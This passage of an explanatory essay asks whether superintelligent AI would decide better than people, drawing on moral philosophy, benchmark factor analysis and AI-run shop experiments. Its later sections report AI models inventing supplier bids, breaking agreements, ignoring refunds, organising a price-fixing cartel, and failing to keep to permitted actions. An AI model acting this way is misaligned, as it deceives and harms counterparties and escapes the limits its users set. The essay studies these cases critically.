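Learning moral facts may also take more than reasoning. Meincke and colleagues mention scholars who think that moral judgement requires having felt joy and suffering. If those scholars are right, a machine that feels nothing lacks evidence that it can't get by thinking more. It could still learn a lot from what people say about their feelings, much as a judge who has never lost a child can learn from parents who have.

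It is also unclear whom a superintelligence should learn morality from. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist scored the possible responses on four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and chose the one she judged right. MedEthEx then looked for a rule that fitted all her choices. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it would predict what its trainer would say. Today's models learn from millions of people, but averaging their opinions doesn't necessarily produce a better one.

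### If "better" depends on a standard

If there are no moral facts, one moral decision can be better than another only by somebody's values. A machine could still improve on many human moral decisions, because many moral disagreements are partly about non-moral facts.

Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients. The younger patient would gain 20 years from it and can wait a few months. The older one would gain 8 years and will die this week without it. Some doctors want to save as many years of life as possible, while others want to treat the sickest patient first.

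If the younger patient has a 50% chance of getting another liver in time, giving this one to the older patient saves 18 years on average: 8 for him and half of 20 for her. Giving it to her saves 20, so the two groups of doctors disagree. If a machine found that her chance was really 70%, treating him first would save 22 years on average, and both groups would choose him. That finding would settle this case but not which aim is right. Whenever her chance is below 60%, the doctors would still disagree, however accurate the forecast.

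A machine might also help people work out what their aims are. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* describes an approach that defines an AI system's values as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them directly. A doctor could ask what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer, and a superintelligence might predict this better than she could.

That would be an improvement by her own standard, but two doctors might still disagree after unlimited reflection. One person can also have conflicting standards. Someone without children might think a childless life is better, then become a parent and be sure it was worse. A machine could predict both opinions perfectly, but the prediction wouldn't show which one should count.

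### Skill and aims

Even if a superintelligence knew what people should do, it might not want to do it. The orthogonality thesis, which *Superintelligence 9* summarises from Bostrom's 2014 book, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple agent can't have a goal it can't understand, and an agent that wanted to be stupid might make itself so.

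The thesis can be true even if there are moral facts, because an agent might know that an act is wrong and not care. Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. Even if that is true of people, a machine could predict our moral judgements accurately without making any of its own. And a slight reluctance might not outweigh a strong goal.

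Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful. They report that people who are good at managing their own thinking also care more about the common good, and suggest that wise machines might too. The evidence comes from humans, who share an evolutionary history and usually grow up depending on other people, so it may not carry over to machines. Several psychological theories also define wisdom as including concern for the common good. By those definitions, a selfish machine can't be wise, even if it is very clever.

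The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to have bad aims, particularly if its developers worked hard to give it good ones. But if the thesis is true, the machine's skill alone is no evidence that its aims are good. This also matters for epistemic deference, because a machine with bad aims could know the right answer and lie about it.

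### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if a machine knew best and were honest, this would not give it the right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he opposes, which claims that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny the first or second claim. Estlund instead rejects the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what the state should do, but asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

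His reason is that authority needs a justification that reasonable people can generally accept. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers giving economists more votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and he thinks this makes it wrong to expect everyone to accept economists' authority, even if the doubters are mistaken.

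Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thinks that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a different answer from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others, whether or not experts have a special right to it. His argument does not transfer easily to machines, because a well-informed voter does not become incompetent when someone builds a machine that knows more.

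A more practical objection to Estlund is that people already defer to experts. Patients take the pills their doctors prescribe, and governments let central bankers set interest rates. But a patient can refuse the pills or change doctors, and a legislature can usually change a central bank's powers. Expertise is a good reason to appoint doctors and central bankers, but their authority comes from the patient's consent or the law. Estlund can accept this, since he says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that bosses can be legitimate.

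These examples support letting a superintelligence make some decisions if people authorise it and can change their minds. That safeguard is weaker where people have no independent way to check the decisions. Voters can see whether inflation has risen, but if a machine allocated livers by a moral theory that nobody else understood, they would have little basis for deciding whether to keep using the machine.

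### Which decisions to hand over

The four views would hand over different decisions.

| View | What the machine could decide | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic deference | Questions of fact and of morality, once there is good reason to think it is more reliable | Questions on which its reliability or honesty is in doubt |
| No moral facts | How best to meet aims that people have set | The aims and the weights between them |
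| Orthogonality thesis | Only decisions for which people have good evidence about its aims | Decisions that would be disastrous if its aims were bad |
| Estlund's view | Whatever people have authorised it to decide | The power to give and withdraw that authority |

In the liver case, all four could let the machine estimate how long each patient would live, if people had checked its forecasts and had reason to trust its motives. They disagree about who should choose between saving the most years and treating the sickest first. Someone who accepts epistemic deference might eventually leave that choice to the machine. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts would leave it to the hospital or the public, as a court has to decide how much a defendant's job matters compared with a missed hearing. Estlund would ask who had given the machine the power to allocate livers, even if its choice was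 right.

Private advice is easier to delegate to a machine because the person who asks can ignore the answer. Estlund's objection doesn't apply to someone who asks a machine whether to forgive her brother. Many people are wary of such advice at first. Before seeing any advice, participants in Meincke and colleagues' main experiment preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Those who read both answers and knew which came from the machine preferred the human 53.2% of the time.

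*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that such advisers should encourage people to question their own assumptions instead of giving verdicts. This would leave the decision about the brother with the person who has to live with it. The machine would still influence her decision, because asking what she lost in the theft may lead her to a different answer than asking what her brother was like as a child.

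## Does good decision-making carry over from one domain to another?

Nobody can test a machine on every decision it might face, so people have to judge it by the decisions it has already made. How well those predict its decisions in a new domain depends on whether skill in one domain usually comes with skill in others. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Answer key | Feedback | Headroom | Opponent | Agreed aims | Main advantage | Result so far |
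|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Final score | Minutes to hours | Large | Yes | Yes | Speed, and judgement trained by it | Ahead of the best professionals, but loses to the ring attack |
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Minutes | Unknown | No | On truth, less so on understanding | Speed | Riemann proof with an expert's help, but no contest against mathematicians |
| Research | Experiments, but none for choosing questions | Minutes to years | Unknown | No | Partly | Speed | Beat researchers' untested ideas when it got scores; wrote two rejected papers without them |
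| Medicine | Confirmed diagnosis, but rarely one for treatment | Days to years | Large for a lone generalist, unknown for a team | No | Mostly | Memory | Ahead of lone generalists on written cases |
| Courts | Only for released defendants | Months | Limited by later events | No | No | Memory, through consistent use of the facts | Ahead of New York judges in simulations; a simpler score did worse than Wisconsin judges |
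| Forecasting | The event itself | Days to years | Disputed | Rarely | Yes | Speed | About level with superforecasters |
| Persuasion | Change of opinion, but not whether it was for the better | Minutes | Limited by the listener's time | Sometimes | Often not | Speed | Ahead of elite debaters in text, level with them at human speed |
| Moral advice | None | None | Unknown | No | No | Memory | Rated about as useful as a newspaper ethicist's |

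AI's clearest wins are in Go and mathematics, where a definite result comes quickly and people agree on what counts as success. It also has a clear lead in persuasion, but only by the persuader's standard, which is whether listeners change their minds. In moral advice, where there are no agreed answers to check against, nobody has shown that AI is ahead.

Machines may be weaker in such domains because they have had less feedback to learn from. But they would look weaker there even if they were just as good as in other domains, because researchers need an answer key to demonstrate a lead. The table is consistent with both explanations.

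It also doesn't show that any one machine is good at all eight. KataGo can't diagnose a patient, and the algorithm that outperformed New York judges can't write a proof. In nearly every case, most of the advantage comes from speed or memory. Both should carry over easily, since a system that reads medical records quickly can read court files just as quickly. It is less clear whether judgement carries over.

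### One general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test usually scored well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He attributed this to a general ability, which he called g. As Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. It also predicts how well they do in education and at work.

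Researchers can find a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation, r, the best sum weights all the tests equally and captures (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, that is 46%, but any one test would explain only 16% of the variation in another. A general factor can therefore look dominant even when each test predicts the others poorly.

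The factor also doesn't have to be a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would correlate anyway if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests happened to share some of them.

AI models show a similar pattern on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that one factor captures about half of the variation in models' scores. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

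Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, even though neither affects the other. Epoch warns that benchmarks will tend to correlate for the same reason when they cover models released over a wide range of dates.

Krakauer partly avoids this problem by comparing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models released after September 2024, when companies began to build models specialised in reasoning, it accounted for 64%. The drop could mean that AI abilities are becoming less correlated, but the later period includes only four models. With four models, one factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks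 are unrelated.

Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. Epoch's analysis also suggests a weaker second factor. Models that score highly on it are good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named the factor "Claudiness".

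Epoch considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks, and improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. In a contingent world, an AI system would become good at settling custody disputes only if someone deliberately trained it to, and there is no set of known correct decisions to train it on.

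### Predicting performance on an untested task

When the general factor is strong, a high general score is good evidence that a model will do well on any one new task, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on all of them. Suppose a model's general score is two standard deviations above the average model's, and performance on a new task correlates 0.7 with the general factor. We would expect the model to be 1.4 standard deviations above average on that task, and if scores follow a normal distribution, it has about a 97.5% chance of being above average. If there are 100 such tasks and they have only the general factor in common, the chance that the model is above average on all of them is about 8%.

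These predictions are also about how models compare with each other. Principal component analysis typically rescales each set of scores so that the average is zero, which removes any information about how well a person would do. A model could rank first among AI systems on every benchmark and still be worse at tax than an ordinary accountant.

We also can't assume that machines' abilities correlate the way people's do. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is probably clever in other ways, but a calculator isn't. And because benchmarks usually need answer keys, a factor based on them is weak evidence about performance on questions that have none. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained for and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

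### Training in one domain

A more direct way to distinguish a deep world from a contingent one is to train a model in one domain and see whether it improves in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. Each figure in the table is the average score, in percent, on four benchmarks.

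| Benchmarks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation made it much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found the same difference in more than 20 existing models. They think the difference arises because imitation changes a model more. In mathematical answers, reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed the use of many words unrelated to the problem.

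Reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve some general habits of reasoning. But its advantage in other domains may be smaller than the averages suggest, because about two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. An increase that large may be partly due to the model learning to give its answers in the required form. On a benchmark of medical questions, the score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

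*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning on other domains also varied sharply with the training domain. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of performance in two domains, which point in the directions of fastest improvement. A small training step ηg₁ in the first domain then changes performance in the second by about η g₁·g₂. The step improves performance in the second domain if the angle between the gradients is less than 90° and reduces it if the angle is greater. The paper proposes choosing training domains partly by how well these directions agree.

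*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has the most relevant finding for judgement. It compared domains that have an answer key with open-ended ones. Some models earned rewards for answers that a program confirmed were right. Others earned them from a reward model, a separate AI system that estimates how much people would like an answer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. But rewards from an answer key produced only limited improvement on open-ended tasks, whatever the models practised on.

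If that result also holds for the largest models, a machine won't acquire good judgement about open-ended questions just by solving more mathematics problems. The experiments used small models, though. Other AI systems rated the open-ended answers, and as with moral advice, a good rating doesn't prove that an answer was wise.

### Running a shop

Running a small business requires many kinds of decisions, and a mistake in one can affect the others. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while people stocked the shelves.

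Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

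Sonnet 3.7 had one of the five highest scores on Epoch's Claudiness factor, so its skill at computer tasks evidently didn't make it good at running a shop.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of its customers and a way to see what each item had cost. After these changes, the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this phase, says that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same months, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a better model. There was also no person running the same shop for comparison.

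Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled under Cash. It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A second agent does little to improve decisions if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and Cash shared Claudius's underlying model and many of its blind spots.

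Some of the remaining mistakes were strange. Claudius and Cash were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date when an employee warned them that it was illegal. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security officer for less than the minimum wage. During a vote on Cash's name, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted, then announced that a different employee had become chief executive.

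Outsiders easily exploited this gullibility. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested a similar shop that started with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a kind friend would. If so, the models carried a habit from one domain into another where it did harm. The same fault may lead a model to give every customer a discount when running a shop and to tell everyone they were right when giving moral advice.

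### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. Each decision was simple, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures didn't tend to coincide with the model running out of room for new text, so lack of memory doesn't seem to have caused them.

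Newer models are much better at running a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The difference between the two Claude models is much smaller than the margins of error.

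Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model earns about a quarter of that, a wide gap for a system that can help solve open problems in mathematics. But the $63,000 is an estimate of what is possible, not the average of five people's attempts, and real people might forget orders too.

In 2026, Andon Labs also gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and control of a real shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so the $100,000 would cover about 13 months of rent if Luna spent it on nothing else. By September, the shop had few customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many new shops run by people also lose money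 in their first months, so the losses are weak evidence of bad judgement.

### Staying within limits

The final bank balance does not show how a model earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a version of the simulation where several AI agents compete, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The earlier Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel and steered its competitors to expensive suppliers.

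These models no longer give everything away, so they are better at making a profit than Claudius was. Whether they make better decisions depends on the value standard. A shop owner who wants to avoid lawsuits might prefer Claudius, which lost money but didn't cheat anyone on purpose. Some of the models may have realised they were in a simulation, where cheating a supplier hurts nobody.

A more advanced model had a similar problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the actions its users had permitted. A system can be very good at achieving a goal but bad at deciding when to stop and ask. Higher scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks are no evidence that it has learned when to do so.

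### Unfamiliar games

Tests of business skill depend partly on what a model already knows about business. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to remove that advantage by putting AI agents in games they have never played. The agents must work out the rules themselves, and their score depends on how efficiently they do it. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

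In September, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test, depending on the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can draw on at any moment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher figure and says the model has "saturated" the test. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

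The same model produced both scores, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it. In a long game, an agent builds up a record of its moves and their effects, and the software has to filter that record. An agent that loses a rule it worked out 50 moves earlier will play as if it had never understood it. Much of what looks like poor judgement in an AI system may therefore be poor memory, which engineers can fix without improving the model's reasoning.

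But deciding what to remember also takes judgement. A detective who writes down everything still has to notice what is missing. In the games, it soon becomes clear whether a remembered rule works. Claudius also kept notes but still went back to offering discounts. The ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence that memory limits some decisions, but the early Vending-Bench failures suggest that it doesn't limit all of them.

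### The "no free lunch" theorem

Some critics argue that no system can be better at everything, however good its memory. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. Roughly, the theorems imply that all methods of prediction or search perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose ten days in a row have been sunny, and two forecasters predict the eleventh. One always predicts more of the same, and the other always predicts a change. If we treat sun and rain as equally likely, each forecaster is right half the time, and so is anyone else, however intelligent.

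The result depends on the equal weights. In a place where a sunny day follows a sunny day 80% of the time, the first forecaster is right four times as often as the second. Giving every possible world equal weight assumes that past events are no help in predicting future ones, which would make learning impossible. Real weather, diseases and people follow patterns, so a system that is good at finding patterns can be better than people in many domains at once. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence accounts for this by giving more weight to simpler environments.

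The theorem also applies to human brains. If it ruled out a machine better than people at medicine, law and Go, it would also rule out a person better than a mouse at all three.

The writer Kevin Kelly makes a looser argument about trade-offs, comparing a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things adequately and none very well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel adds that some people with extraordinary talents have serious difficulties elsewhere, which suggests that improving one ability weakens another.

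*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to both, points out that most human abilities rise and fall together, the opposite of what a strict trade-off would produce. It argues that many limits on human intelligence are biological. For example, a bigger brain needs more energy and has to fit through the birth canal, and a computer has neither problem. A machine might also switch between ways of thinking when they conflict, which people find hard to do.

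The reply is convincing about biological limits, but specialisation can still have advantages. A general system may never play Go as well as a program built only for Go, at least with the same resources. That doesn't matter much for a comparison with humans, because the general system could use the Go program, as a doctor uses a scanner. It would still have to recognise when the program was unreliable, such as when stones were forming a ring on the board.

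The theorem rules out a machine that is better than every alternative at every conceivable problem. For any fixed method of prediction, one can imagine a world in which its predictions are always wrong. But the claim about superintelligence concerns fields that people care about, so the theorem leaves it open.

### Brainpower or know-how

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, thinks AI already has enough raw intelligence to outperform people in every field. In November 2026, after the Riemann hypothesis proof, he wrote that it mostly lacks "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how, and other tactical constraints", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports. He argued that AI research takes much less intellectual ability than proving the hypothesis, so AI should soon be able to automate that research.

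Some of the evidence supports him. Claudius did much better once it could see what its stock had cost, and Google's medical chatbot was probably less practical than doctors partly because it knew less about the patients and the clinic. If missing information is the main problem, machines could improve quickly in many domains without becoming more intelligent.

However, Wang's argument assumes that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can do the hardest one can do all the others. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard, but a computer could check each step of the proof. In research, it is often easier to do poor work without noticing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had enough money and time, but they still gave up on their ideas too soon. Claudius also had the information it needed about the staff discount, since a customer had explained the problem.

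"Know-how" is also a broad term. An experienced doctor's know-how includes facts she could write down for a machine, but also the ability to tell which facts matter for a particular patient, which is much of what judgement means. Researchers could test Wang's claim by giving a model everything a human expert knows about a case and checking whether the gap closes. Wang also works for a company that is spending heavily on AI, though the company has little to gain from his warning that people could lose control of AI.

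Sceptics point out that AI performance is still uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra completed 56% of tasks on a coding benchmark, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on work from 44 occupations, Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's, so it would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons with the older model. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, so its lower rating may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability.

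Tax work is harder still. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark in which agents have to investigate clients' records and spot problems the clients may have missed, the best model passed only 10.8% of attempts, and Astra passed 4.8%. To pass, an answer has to meet 95% of the scoring criteria. A system with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 40 equally weighted criteria would pass only about 22% of the time. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models get most of the work wrong, but two or three serious errors in a tax return could still harm the client.

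The sceptics are right that, at least for today's systems, success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in tax. Their evidence is a weaker guide to future systems, because models often improve rapidly on a benchmark once developers start working on it. That improvement would also fit Epoch's contingent world, in which developers have to invest in each domain to make progress there.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but they argue in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* (If Anyone Builds It) that this gives people little protection. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far outclass chimpanzees. A machine could have limits and weak spots and still be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

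The comparison shows that a large overall advantage doesn't require one underlying ability, but not that the advantage would extend to every decision. A chimpanzee is probably still better than most people at judging which branch will hold its weight. A machine could be far more capable than humans, and dangerous to them, while making worse decisions in a few domains.
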